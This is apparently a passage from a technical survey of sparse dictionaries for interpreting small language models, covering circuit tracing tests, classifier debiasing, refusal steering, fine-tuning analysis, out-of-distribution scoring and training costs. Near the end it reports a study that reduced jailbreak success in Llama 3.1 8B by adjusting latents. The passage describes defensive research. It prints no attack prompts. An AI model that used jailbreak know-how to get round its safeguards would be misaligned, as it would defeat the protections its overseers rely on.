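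A more direct test uses the MIT software licence, which Gemma 2 2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The graph from a CLT leads almost directly from individual words to "sell", as if the model had simply stored the phrase. The graph from per-layer transcoders includes latents for lists of present-tense verbs, which are also active on unrelated text. When the researchers pushed these latents below zero, the model predicted "selling" instead, and it made the same kind of change in a licence they had invented. The model thus seems to use a general grammatical step that the CLT's graph lacks. This is only one case, and the two sets of transcoders came from different training runs, so the type of transcoder may not be the only cause of the difference between the graphs.

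The same ambiguity arises in the Dallas example, where a path straight from Dallas to Austin could mean that the model recalls the answer directly. In a graph made with a CLT, it could also mean that the dictionary merged two steps into one.

### Testing a graph by changing the model

A graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers test it by intervening in that model. They change the value of a latent or group of latents, add the resulting difference to the outputs of the MLP sublayers over a chosen range of layers, and let the later layers compute as usual. If the graph is right, downstream latents and output tokens should change as the graph implies.

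In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The graph has one path from the words "plays" and "sport" to sports in general, and another from the name to basketball. Suppressing either group of latents made "basketball" much less likely but had a comparatively small effect on the other group, as expected of parallel paths. In the acronym example, suppressing the latents for "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the latents that promote the letters DA.

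They also removed each latent in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much the later latents changed. For each pair of latents, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. In another test, they made the same change in the original model and in the corrected replacement model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The agreement got much worse over the following layers, so short stretches of a graph are more reliable than long chains.

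Some of these confirmations are weaker than they look. With attention frozen, a direct edge between two latents is almost certain to pass, because the test repeats the calculation that produced the edge. Only indirect effects, two or more steps away, provide a real test. To get a clear effect, the researchers also often had to reverse a latent's value instead of setting it to zero, and for groups of latents they chose the range of layers where the effect was largest.

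Testing latents one at a time can also miss what they do together. In experiments on CLTs, *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) found that removing a single latent usually had no effect. On average, only about 185 latents per circuit had any effect in Gemma 2 2B, and about 255 in Llama 3.2 1B. Other latents may have compensated for the missing one, so a latent may matter even if removing it alone has no effect.

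Such a test may or may not catch a skipped step, depending on how the researcher sets it up. In the hand-built network, the shortcut latent for the case where a and c are true writes e and g to the first layer's output and the answer to the second's. Removing everything it writes makes the answer disappear, as the CLT's circuit predicts, so the wrong circuit passes the test. If the researcher removes only what the latent writes to the first layer, the CLT's circuit predicts that the answer will survive, since the latent writes it directly. In the real network, the answer disappears because the second layer no longer has anything to combine.

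## What researchers use these dictionaries for in small models

A researcher who trains a dictionary gets thousands of latents without specifying in advance what to look for. Some research questions need such a list, while others start from a concept the researcher can already name. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this difference explains why dictionaries have succeeded in some studies and failed in others.

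### Finding concepts nobody specified

The best-known failures come from tasks where the researcher chooses a concept in advance, either to detect it in a text or to make a model write about it. In the successful studies, researchers use the dictionary to find concepts, for example to learn which properties of a headline attract readers or what a model represents when it begins the second line of a poem. Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown if the researcher could not have named it beforehand, even if it is a familiar one such as surprise.

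Their main example is an earlier study by Movva and co-workers of news headlines and how much readers engaged with each one. The researchers turned every headline into an embedding (here, one vector for the whole text) and trained a sparse autoencoder on these vectors. The latents included one for protests, one for "how to" questions and one for economic inequality. The researchers selected the latents that best predicted engagement and had a language model label them. Each label became a hypothesis of the form "headlines that mention this get more engagement". The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, using topic models or selecting coordinates of the embedding directly, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

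This analysis required one dictionary and no intervention on a model, because the claim is about readers. The claim is only correlational, so mentioning a protest in a headline might not attract them.

Claims about a model need more support. In the other example, from Lindsey's group at Anthropic, a large model had just written a line of verse ending in "grab it". Before it started the next line, a latent for words that rhyme with "it" and another for "rabbit", the word that ended that line, were already active. This suggested that the model plans its rhymes, and the group confirmed it by intervening. That work relied on dictionaries covering the whole model.

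An unreliable dictionary does less harm in discovery than in detection. Once a latent has led a researcher to suspect that protests matter, people or a language model can label every headline that mentions a protest, and the researcher can test the hypothesis with those labels without using the latent again. A latent that misses half of the relevant headlines, for instance because of absorption, may therefore still lead to a correct finding, even though it would be a poor detector.

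Peng and colleagues give two reasons why dictionaries are the wrong tool when the concept is known. The first is that a latent is calculated from the activation, so it can't carry information that the activation lacks, and the reconstruction loses some. The second is that, for steering, instruction-tuned models are already good at mentioning something when asked. The first reason is incomplete, since a classifier with few training examples might learn faster from a sparse description even if some information is missing, and only experiments can settle whether it does. Peng and colleagues don't rule out that dictionaries will become competitive on known concepts. They also accept that someone who thinks the most important problems involve known concepts could agree with their analysis and still see no reason to do more research on dictionaries.

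Checking a hypothesis also can't reveal a concept for which the dictionary has no latent. Most dictionaries encode one token at a time, so their latents tend to represent particular words and formatting. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of backtracking, where a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. A latent for the word "wait" responds to some of these cases, but it also responds to "Please wait by the entrance" and misses backtracking that is worded differently.

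Researchers trained two dictionaries on Qwen3.5-9B: an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary and one that encodes the average activation of a passage of 32 to 512 tokens. Among 1,000 random latents from each, 17.2% in the ordinary dictionary and 34.8% in the passage-level one represented concepts that no simple rule about words or punctuation could capture. When the researchers removed the telltale words from examples of backtracking, the passage-level dictionary still detected 66% of them, while the ordinary one detected less than 5%. The percentages may differ for smaller models, but the gap comes from the training objective, which is the same at any size.

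### Removing an unwanted cue from a classifier

A classifier can learn the wrong property from its training data. For example, one trained to tell professors from nurses may learn to recognise gender instead if every professor in the training biographies is a man and every nurse is a woman. Its accuracy on similar biographies won't reveal the mistake. Most remedies require more data, in which gender and profession don't coincide. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tried to do without such data by finding the latents the classifier relied on and removing those unrelated to profession.

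"Sparse Feature Circuits" trained dictionaries on Pythia-70M for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer, and for the embeddings. Each dictionary had 32,768 latents, for a total of about 600,000. Measuring the effect of every latent directly would mean running the model again for each one, so the paper estimated the effects from gradients.

Marks and colleagues first tried this on grammar. Changing "The teacher" to "The teachers" should make "are" more likely than "is". If one latent rises from 0 to 3 when the word changes, and each unit of increase near its original value adds 0.2 to the difference between the log probabilities of "are" and "is", the latent's estimated effect is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. One backward pass through the model gives this rate for every latent. The estimate is inaccurate if the rate changes between 0 and 3, which happened mainly in the earliest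 layers, so they averaged the rate over ten points between the two values.

The circuit consists of the latents with the largest effects, together with error terms for what the dictionaries fail to reconstruct. Unlike an attribution graph for one prompt, it can describe a set of similar sentences. For choosing the right form of a verb, fewer than 100 latents and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. This comparison overstates the latents' advantage, because each error term counts as one unit but is an entire vector. Leaving out the error terms for the residual stream severely damaged the model's performance.

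A smaller circuit, with 86 latents and error terms, shows how the model handles "The athlete that the managers like". Some latents detect that "athlete" is singular. Others detect the start of the clause about the managers and help carry the information that "athlete" is singular to the end of that clause. A third group makes singular verbs more likely. This account is easy to follow, but the circuit reproduces only 21% of the model's performance.

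For the biographies, Marks and colleagues trained a linear classifier on layer 4 activations, averaged over all the tokens in a text. They estimated how much the classifier's output would change if each latent were set to zero, inspected the most influential latents by hand, and judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. They set these 55 to zero and, in a second version, also trained the classifier further on the same biased data. The test set had equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

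*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, later repeated the experiment with fewer latents and with none. The table combines both sets of results. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on its worst group out of four (male and female professors, male and female nurses).

| Procedure | Accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on biased data | 61.9% | 24.4% |
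| 55 latents removed | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| 55 latents removed, classifier trained further | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Only the 10 embedding latents removed | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Only the other 45 latents removed | 84% | 58.5% |
| Gendered words deleted from the text, classifier on layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

Removing the latents had the intended effect on the balanced test set. The classifier's answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time before the removal and 54.0% afterwards, which is close to chance.

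The task did not really need a suite, however, because ten latents from the dictionary for the embeddings, where the model has not yet combined any words, produced most of the effect. Deleting pronouns and words such as "Mr", which requires no dictionary, worked even better, although the result depends on the layer. With the classifier on layer 4, as in the original experiment, deletion gave 86.5%.

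Deleting words requires knowing that gender is the problem, and Peng and colleagues recommend using dictionaries to discover such problems. But anyone could have guessed the problem with these biographies, so the post concludes that the task is too easy to show whether the method is useful. It suggests trying to improve a classifier that detects deception, where the relevant property is unlikely to show up in single words.

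### Steering a model towards refusal

Researchers can use the same decoder directions to push a model towards a behaviour. He et al. tried to make the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B refuse both harmful and harmless requests by strengthening a single latent. They also ran the experiment on Qwen3-4B.

They chose the layer without using a dictionary. At each layer, and at several token positions after the request, they subtracted the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Each difference was a candidate direction for refusal. They considered only candidates from the first 80% of the layers, because a direction in the last layers might only suppress the words of a refusal. A candidate also had to produce refusals when added to the model's activations, and removing it had to leave the output on harmless requests nearly unchanged. Of the candidates that met these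 conditions, they chose the one whose removal left the fewest refusals of harmful requests. For Qwen3-1.7B, it came from layer 18 of 28.

He and his colleagues found the latent using a single example, a request for help breaking into a computer system followed by a one-sentence refusal. They ran the example through the model, tested every latent at layer 18 that was active on at least five tokens of the refusal, and chose the most effective one. While the model wrote its answers, they added the latent's decoder direction, multiplied by a fixed strength, to the residual stream at every token except the first.

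The test used 2,000 safe and 1,526 unsafe prompts from XSTest, WildGuard and a mixture of other collections. A response counted as a refusal if it contained any of twelve phrases, including "I'm sorry", "I can't" and "As an AI". These are the refusal rates for Qwen3-1.7B:

| Prompts | Safe, no steering | Safe, steered | Unsafe, no steering | Unsafe, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 4.4% | 9.6% | 59.5% | 76.0% |
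| WildGuard | 4.3% | 18.3% | 26.3% | 40.1% |
| Mixture | 0.9% | 10.6% | 41.7% | 66.7% |

Steering raised the refusal rate everywhere, but by far less than the researchers said they were aiming for, since the model still answered more than 80% of the safe prompts. It also failed as a safety measure on WildGuard, because refusals rose about as much for safe prompts (14.0 percentage points) as for unsafe ones (13.8). Steering had a stronger effect on the larger model, raising its refusal rate on XSTest from 68.5% to 95% for unsafe prompts and from 3.2% to 51.6% for safe ones.

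Strengthening a random latent instead almost eliminated refusals. On the mixture's unsafe prompts, the rate for Qwen3-1.7B fell from 41.7% to 0.3%. He and colleagues conclude that the choice of latent is critical, and the two latents did have opposite effects. But the result also suggests that the intervention was strong enough to disrupt the model whichever latent was strengthened. Counting refusal phrases doesn't show whether a model has started to help with harmful requests or has stopped making sense. It can also misclassify a helpful answer as a refusal if the answer contains "I can't".

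As the strength of the push increased, refusals of unsafe prompts first rose and then fell to nearly zero. He et al. chose the best range of strengths using results on the same three prompt collections, so the rates in the table are probably somewhat optimistic.

This experiment is entirely an intervention, and it needed only one dictionary, at the chosen layer. The search for that layer had already produced a refusal direction, using some averages and test runs. Because He and colleagues compared their latent with a random one but not with that direction, it is unclear what the dictionary added.

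### What fine-tuning changes

Companies usually adapt a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of the behaviour they want. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) used published dictionaries to look for what fine-tuning changes inside Gemma 3 1B. Chopra fine-tuned four copies of the instruction-tuned model. He trained one on logical inference, one on school mathematics and one on refusing harmful requests, using 2,000 examples for each. He trained the fourth on only 50 examples of calling software tools.

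Chopra took nine dictionaries from the Gemma Scope 2 suite, in three widths for each of layers 7, 13 and 22, and kept them fixed. He ran the same test texts through the model before and after fine-tuning, then compared the activations and, separately, the latent values. The table gives the cosine similarities for dictionaries with 262,144 latents.

| Task | Activations, layer 7 | Latents, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Latents, layer 22 |
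|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra reads this as a large change in meaning that does not show in the raw activations. A simpler explanation for some of the gap may be that activations often contain a large component that is the same for every text. If that component has length 5 and the part specific to the text has length 1, replacing the specific part with a perpendicular one still leaves a cosine similarity of 25/26, or about 0.96. These dictionaries subtract a fixed vector before encoding, so their latents respond mainly to the specific part. Subtracting the average activation might reveal much of the same change without a dictionary.

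Thresholds can also exaggerate a small shift, because a slight decrease can completely switch off a latent that was just above its threshold. Chopra does not report how far the latents would move after an arbitrary change of the same size, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop is due to fine-tuning in particular.

Next, to find which latents had changed, he took the difference between the activations before and after fine-tuning and used a standard decomposition to find its main directions. The largest direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the variation at layer 7, depending on the task, and 17% to 33% at layer 22. He then pushed the original activations a typical distance along each direction, counted the latents that switched on or off, and picked out the directions that switched unusually many. For each of these, he looked up the labels of the ten latents that switched most often,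 and a language model sorted the labels into seven categories.

At layer 22, four of the ten latents for logical inference (40%) and five of the twenty for mathematics (25%) were labelled as related to programming, although neither task involves code. Chopra concludes that fine-tuning disturbs parts of the model unrelated to the task. These counts are small, however, and they depend on labels that nobody tested on this material.

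Chopra claims that training a model to refuse affects early layers more than late ones, unlike the other three tasks. His evidence is a count of 30 switched latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But he took ten latents for every direction he singled out, so these counts show only that he singled out three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, not how many latents changed. The similarities in the table show that refusal training, like the other three tasks, changed the latents more at layer 22.

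Chopra did not check any of the study's findings by changing the fine-tuned model, and ran activations through the dictionaries without running the rest of the model on the output. It is therefore unknown whether any of these latents affects what the model writes. Comparing layers required several dictionaries, and Chopra used a published suite instead of training them.

### Recognising text outside what a model has learned

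Models often do worse on text unlike their training data, but nobody can say exactly what a model trained on much of the internet has not seen. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, avoided this problem by training their own 25-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 architecture. They trained it only on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. These stories should contain no spelling mistakes, so any misspelled word was unfamiliar to the model, and the researchers could control how many there were. The model read one character at a time, so a typo did not change how the text was divided into tokens.

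They trained one dictionary of 4,096 latents on the residual stream of each of the eight layers. They used an L1 penalty because TopK would have fixed the number of active latents, which was the quantity they wanted to measure. As they misspelled more of the words, the number of different latents active over a passage rose almost linearly. With a typo in every word, that number was nearly 30% higher at layer 6 than on clean text.

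Suresh and colleagues describe the additional latents as spurious concepts, but the count alone doesn't establish this. Random typos add different strings of letters to a text, and that variety alone may activate more latents. The dictionaries were also trained only on clean stories, so the typos were outside their training data as well as the model's. However, the argument doesn't depend on any one latent being labeled correctly. The researchers also found that their measures were stable across dictionaries trained from different random starts, even though such dictionaries share only some of their latents.

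To put a number on how unusual a text is, they combined two quantities into an energy score:

energy = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ f_i log((1 − p_i) / p_i)

The first term is the reconstruction error divided by s, the median error on the training text. In the second term, f_i is the value of latent i and p_i is the share of training examples on which it is active. A latent with a value of 2.0 adds 2.0 × log 99, or about 9.2, if it is active on 1% of training examples, and nothing if it is active on half of them. A high score thus means that the dictionary reconstructs the activation badly, represents it with rarely active latents, or both. At layer 6, the average score rose from 528 on clean text to 569 on text with typos in half the words.

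The researchers then used the score to choose training data. They sorted misspelled passages into ten equal groups by score, fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each group, and tested all the copies on other misspelled stories. With scores from layer 6, training on passages above the 70th percentile gave a loss more than 3% lower than training on the bottom tenth. This is some evidence that the score reflects what the model has yet to learn, and not only the dictionary's failures. In the middle layers, though, passages with medium scores were the most useful, so anyone using this method has to test which layer and range work best.

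Energy also did better than entropy and Mahalanobis distance, two established measures of unusual data, with a lower loss in all ten groups. That is puzzling if all three measures sorted the same passages, because a better ordering should improve the top groups and worsen the bottom ones.

Nobody changed the additional latents in the small model to see whether they cause mistakes. The fine-tuning experiment only tests whether the score is useful. Computing the score takes one dictionary, and the other seven were for comparing layers.

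Suresh and colleagues tried to correct latents in Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model than those considered here. They used a published dictionary at layer 19 to study jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Successful jailbreaks activated more latents at the last token of the prompt than failed ones did. The researchers trained small additions to the attention weights of the earlier layers so that the latents for successful jailbreaks moved towards their average values for failed ones. The success rate on 1,988 new prompts fell from 46% to 7%, and the model did not refuse more harmless requests than before. The training could also have altered the activations in other ways, so this doesn't establish that the additional latents made the jailbreaks work.

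## Where the compute, memory and storage go

Steering a model towards refusal required a dictionary at only one layer, but tracing a circuit requires one at every layer, and sometimes at several sites in each. For a model with a billion parameters, training one dictionary takes less compute than running the model over the training text, but training a full suite takes several times more. Cross-layer transcoders take even more compute, because each latent has many decoder vectors.

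### The cost of one dictionary

Compute is used to run the language model on the training text, which produces the activations, and to train the dictionary on those activations. By the earlier rule of thumb, running a language model with P parameters takes about 2P FLOPs per token. This estimate leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention sublayers, which add little on short texts.

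A dictionary has nM weights in its encoder and nM in its decoder, or 2nM in total, ignoring biases. Training takes about 6 FLOPs per weight for each token, two to compute the reconstruction and four to compute the gradients. The total is therefore about 12nM FLOPs per token.

The total of 12nM operations is for a dense dictionary, where the program does the multiplications for every latent, including those that are zero. Gao and colleagues' code skips the inactive latents everywhere except in the encoder's forward pass. That pass takes 2nM operations, a sixth of the total, which is consistent with their estimate that skipping inactive latents can reduce compute by at most a factor of six.

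For Gemma 3 1B, n is 1,152. With 16,384 latents, a dictionary has 2 × 1,152 × 16,384 = 38 million parameters, and each training token takes 12 × 1,152 × 16,384 = 226 million FLOPs. The table gives the totals for 4 billion tokens. The last column is based on Ameisen and colleagues' assumption that an H100 runs at half its peak speed, or about 1.8 × 10^18 FLOPs per hour.

| Job | FLOPs | H100-hours |
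|---|---|---|
| Running the model once over the text | 8.0 × 10^18 | 4.4 |
| One dictionary, 16,384 latents | 9.1 × 10^17 | 0.5 |
| 26 dictionaries (one per layer) | 2.4 × 10^19 | 13 |
| 78 dictionaries (three per layer) | 7.1 × 10^19 | 39 |
| 78 dictionaries, 262,144 latents each | 1.1 × 10^21 | 630 |

Producing the activations takes nearly nine times as much compute as training one dictionary on them. Someone who wants only the middle layer can stop the model there, which roughly halves the compute for producing activations but still leaves it much larger than the compute for training. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), which gives the dictionary a new activation function with adjustable coefficients, reports that in practice, too, running the language model took most of the compute in each training step.

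At this size, everything needed for training fits in the memory of an ordinary graphics card. Training with Adam usually requires storing four numbers per parameter: its value, its gradient and two running averages. At four bytes each, that is 16 bytes per parameter, or 0.6 GB for the whole dictionary. The pre-activations for a batch of 4,096 tokens add about 0.3 GB, and the language model's weights add 2 GB.

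The memory needed for a dictionary's parameters and pre-activations grows in proportion to its width. With about a million latents (2^20), the parameters take 39 GB and the pre-activations 17 GB, together most of an H100's 80 GB. A dictionary that needs more memory than one chip has must be split across several. Gao and colleagues divided their dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4 into 512 parts.

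### From one dictionary to a suite

Running the model over the text once produces the activations at every layer and site, so the model's compute stays the same however many dictionaries a researcher trains, while each dictionary adds its own. In the Gemma 3 1B example, nine dictionaries together use more compute than the model, and 78 use nearly nine times as much as the model.

A similar ratio holds for models of any size if the expansion factor c stays fixed. The dictionary width is then M = cn, so training one dictionary takes 12n × cn = 12cn² FLOPs per token. A standard transformer layer has about 12n² parameters (4n² in the attention sublayer and 8n² in the MLP sublayer), so running it takes about 24n² FLOPs per token. Training one dictionary therefore takes about as much compute as running c/2 layers. With s sites in every layer, training the full suite takes about as much as running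 the whole model cs/2 times. For c = 16 and s = 3, that is 24 forward passes per token.

This derivation ignores the embedding table and assumes that every layer has 12n² parameters. The second assumption is almost exactly right for GPT-2 small but not for Gemma 3 1B. With the example's expansion factor of 14.2, the formula gives 21 forward passes for Gemma instead of nine. The embedding table holds about 300 million of the model's billion parameters. The remaining 700 million work out to 27 million per layer, or about 20n². Counting only these, the suite takes as much compute as about 13 forward passes. For recent models, cs/2 is too high by a factor of about two, but it still shows what the amount of compute depends on.

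The formula also assumes that activation vectors have the same length at every site. The vectors for the neurons of an MLP sublayer are typically four times as long. A dictionary for them has 16 times as many weights at the same expansion factor, because both n and M are four times as large.

Training the language model takes 6P FLOPs per token, the equivalent of three forward passes. Training a suite with c = 16 and s = 3 therefore takes eight times as much compute per token as training the model under study. It is still feasible because a suite needs billions of training tokens, not the trillions the model needed.

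Wider dictionaries need more tokens if they are trained until they stop improving. Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries for GPT-2 small to that point and found that the number of tokens needed grew roughly as M^0.6, so total compute grows roughly as M^1.6. Making a dictionary 16 times as wide would then take about 84 times as much compute, compared with 16 times as much for a fixed number of tokens. Few researchers train for that long. The experiments with different amounts of data showed that reconstruction is already good long before that point, although the latents keep changing.

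There is no agreed width or L0, so a suite meant for general use has to offer several of each, which further multiplies the number of dictionaries. With two widths and five L0 values, the 78 dictionaries for Gemma 3 1B would become 780.

### Storing and reading the activations

A researcher can feed activations to the dictionary as the model produces them or save them to disk first. At 16 bits per number, one activation of Gemma 3 1B takes up 2,304 bytes, so 4 billion activations from one site in one layer fill 9.2 terabytes, and all 78 sites need about 720 terabytes. In 32-bit precision, each finished dictionary takes up only 150 megabytes, and the whole suite takes up 12 gigabytes.

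The disks must also be fast. Training takes 12M FLOPs and reads two bytes for each number in an activation, or 6M FLOPs per byte regardless of n. A narrow dictionary therefore needs less compute per byte and gets through its data faster than a wide one. In the example, an H100 could finish training a dictionary of 16,384 latents in half an hour, but only if the disks delivered about 5 gigabytes per second. With slower disks, the chip would spend much of its time waiting for data.

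*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind dealt with this while training a suite for the Gemma 2 models. Training a single dictionary for the 9-billion-parameter model required more than 1 gibibyte of data per second. Servers each read one slice of the data and passed it to several training jobs at once, so dictionaries with different sparsity levels could share one read of the disks. If a job fell behind, the servers reread the data to supply the batches it had missed.

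Lieberum and colleagues stored activations so they could retrain dictionaries at will. They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as recomputing them once. They expected this to hold in general, but said that limited disk space, slow disks and settings known in advance favour computing activations as needed.

Storage also has a smaller advantage for small models. For Gemma 2 9B, where n is 3,584, one stored vector takes up 14,336 bytes at 32-bit precision and saves up to 18 billion FLOPs, or about 1.3 million FLOPs per byte. For GPT-2 small, a vector takes up 3,072 bytes and saves 248 million FLOPs, or about 81,000 per byte. That is about a sixteenth as much per byte, enough to cancel out a tenfold advantage. Rerunning a small model for each new batch of dictionaries may therefore be cheaper, especially for someone who trains all the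 dictionaries in one go.

### Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2

Readers can check the formulas against the Gemma Scope suite, because Lieberum and colleagues list every dictionary in it and the number of tokens used to train each one. The main release has more than 400 dictionaries with over 30 million latents in total. It covers the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, as well as a few layers of Gemma 2 27B and of the instruction-tuned 9B model. Dictionaries with 16,384 latents were trained on 4 billion tokens, those with about a million on 16 billion, and the rest on 8 billion.

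Applying 12nM to each entry and multiplying by its tokens gives these totals for one sparsity level:

| Part of the suite | FLOPs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 16,384 latents, 78 sites | 1.4 × 10^20 | 1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 65,536 latents, 78 sites | 1.1 × 10^21 | 10% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,384 latents, 126 sites | 3.6 × 10^20 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,072 latents, 126 sites | 5.7 × 10^21 | 48% |
| Both models, about a million latents, 6 sites | 3.6 × 10^21 | 30% |
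| Everything else | 9 × 10^20 | 8% |
| Total | 1.2 × 10^22 | 100% |

The release has more than 2,000 dictionaries across all sparsity levels, or about five for each of the 400. Multiplying the total by five gives about 6 × 10^22 FLOPs.

Lieberum and colleagues report using over 20% of the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so at 6 FLOPs per parameter per token its training took about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOPs. The formula gives 19% of that. Google DeepMind's release announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), puts the figure at about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. That model was trained on 8 trillion tokens, so 15% is roughly 6.5 × 10^22 FLOPs, close to the other two figures. Running the language models to get the activations adds less than 2% if they run only once.

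Almost 80% of the compute went to wide dictionaries, namely the 131,072-latent set for the 9B model and the six sites with a million latents. Training the narrow suite for Gemma 2 2B at a single sparsity level would take about 78 H100-hours. A laboratory with one H100 could do this in a few days if it could supply the activations fast enough.

Each wide dictionary also took a long time to train. With 131,072 latents, a batch of 4,096 activations took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, which ran at about 51% of their peak speed. At that rate, training on 8 billion tokens takes nearly 2 million batches, or about 24 hours. The training steps for narrow dictionaries were so short that moving data onto the chips took longer than the calculation, so Lieberum and colleagues split the data between the chips instead of splitting the dictionary.

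Training Gemma Scope involved storing about 20 pebibytes of activations at 32-bit precision. One site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B took about 100 tebibytes for 8 billion tokens, and all the sites of the 2B and 9B models took about 17 pebibytes. Storing the activations at 16-bit precision would have halved these figures. For an outside group, storage on this scale is a bigger obstacle than the compute needed to train a narrow suite of autoencoders.

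Gemma Scope 2, which McDougall and colleagues trained for the Gemma 3 models, is larger in almost every respect.

| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered in every layer | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B |
| Widths in every layer | 16,384; also 65,536 (2B) or 131,072 (9B) | 16,384 and 262,144 |
| Transcoders | 2B only | All five models, with and without a linear path |
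| Cross-layer transcoders | None | 270M and 1B only |
| Instruction-tuned models | Three layers of 9B | All five models |
| Activations stored | About 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) | About 110 petabytes |
| Parameters trained | Hundreds of billions | Over 1 trillion |

Four layers of each Gemma 3 model also have dictionaries of other widths, with up to a million latents for the residual stream. These layers share a set of crosscoders, which are dictionaries that compute latents from the activations at one layer and use them to reconstruct the activations at that layer and later ones.

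Gemma 3 1B alone has 78 sites, each with autoencoders at two widths and two sparsity levels. That makes 312 autoencoders, not counting the additional ones for the four layers. Together they have about 100 billion parameters, a hundred times as many as the model itself. To save compute on the autoencoders for the instruction-tuned models, McDougall and colleagues started from those for the original models and trained them further on chat data.

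### Why cross-layer transcoders cost more

A per-layer transcoder has as many parameters as an autoencoder of the same width, so the same formulas apply. A cross-layer transcoder needs more decoder matrices because its latents also write to later layers. In a three-layer model, the latents that read at layer 1 write to three layers, those at layer 2 write to two, and those at layer 3 write to one, which makes six decoder matrices. With L layers, there are L(L+1)/2. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, so a cross-layer transcoder for it needs 351 decoder matrices, compared with 26 for a set of per-layer transcoders.

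The smaller CLT width for Gemma 3 1B is 262,144 latents. If this is the total for all layers, there are about 10,000 latents per layer. The encoder has 262,144 × 1,152 = 0.3 billion parameters. Each latent has 13.5 decoder vectors on average, so the decoder has 4.1 billion parameters. Together they have about 4.4 billion, over four times as many as the model. Per-layer transcoders with the same total number of latents would have 0.6 billion. At 16 bytes per parameter, training the CLT needs about 70 GB for the parameters alone, which nearly fills an H100.

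McDougall and colleagues say that the number of parameters in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) grows with the square of the number of layers if the number of latents per layer stays fixed. Compute grows the same way if the decoder is dense. If the total number of latents stays fixed instead, the growth is only proportional to the number of layers, because each layer then has fewer latents. Either way, CLTs for deep models need many parameters and a lot of compute, and the team trained them only for its two smallest models.

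Ameisen and colleagues estimated the resources needed to train CLTs for Gemma 2, and *CLT-Forge* reports a measured training time for Llama 3.2 1B. The parameter counts below follow from the number of layers and the lengths of the activation vectors.

| Model | Latents in total | Parameters | Training tokens | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B (measured) | 1 million | 20 billion | 300 million | 136 |
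| Gemma 2 2B (estimated) | 2 million | 67 billion | 1 billion | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B (estimated) | 5 million | 400 billion | 3 billion | 3,844 |

At 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, the Gemma 2 2B run takes 4.0 × 10^20 FLOPs and the 9B run takes 7.3 × 10^21. Ameisen and colleagues give 3.8 × 10^20 and 6.9 × 10^21, about 5% less in both cases. The smaller run would have to be spread over at least 14 H100s, because its 67 billion parameters need more than a terabyte of memory during training. The 210 hours are therefore a total across all the chips, equal to about nine days on one chip.

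The measured run was much less efficient than assumed in the estimates. *CLT-Forge* reports 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 H100-hours, for a CLT with 65,536 latents in each of the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B. The formula gives 3.7 × 10^19 FLOPs, which would take about 20 H100-hours at half the peak speed. The estimates for Gemma 2 may therefore be several times too low for a group without Anthropic's engineering.

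One likely reason is the traffic between chips. When latents are spread over several chips, each chip computes only its own latents' part of the reconstruction, and the chips have to add up these parts for every batch. A per-layer transcoder reconstructs one vector of length n per token, while a CLT reconstructs one for each layer. Ameisen and colleagues calculate that, for the same amount of compute per chip, a CLT needs more network bandwidth than a per-layer transcoder by a factor equal to the model's number of layers, which is 26 for Gemma 3 1B.

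A CLT also needs a lot of storage, because it uses activations from all layers at once. In the Llama run, the activations for only 300 million tokens took up about 20 terabytes before the library compressed them to about 4 terabytes.

Comparing dictionaries with equal numbers of latents favours the CLT, because each CLT latent takes much more compute and memory than an ordinary one. Ameisen and colleagues compared the two kinds at equal training compute. CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders on some measures and about as well on others, because they needed far fewer latents to reach a given level of performance. However, none of these measures would reveal a CLT that skips steps of the model's computation. The group also says that per-layer transcoders and plain neurons can produce interesting results.

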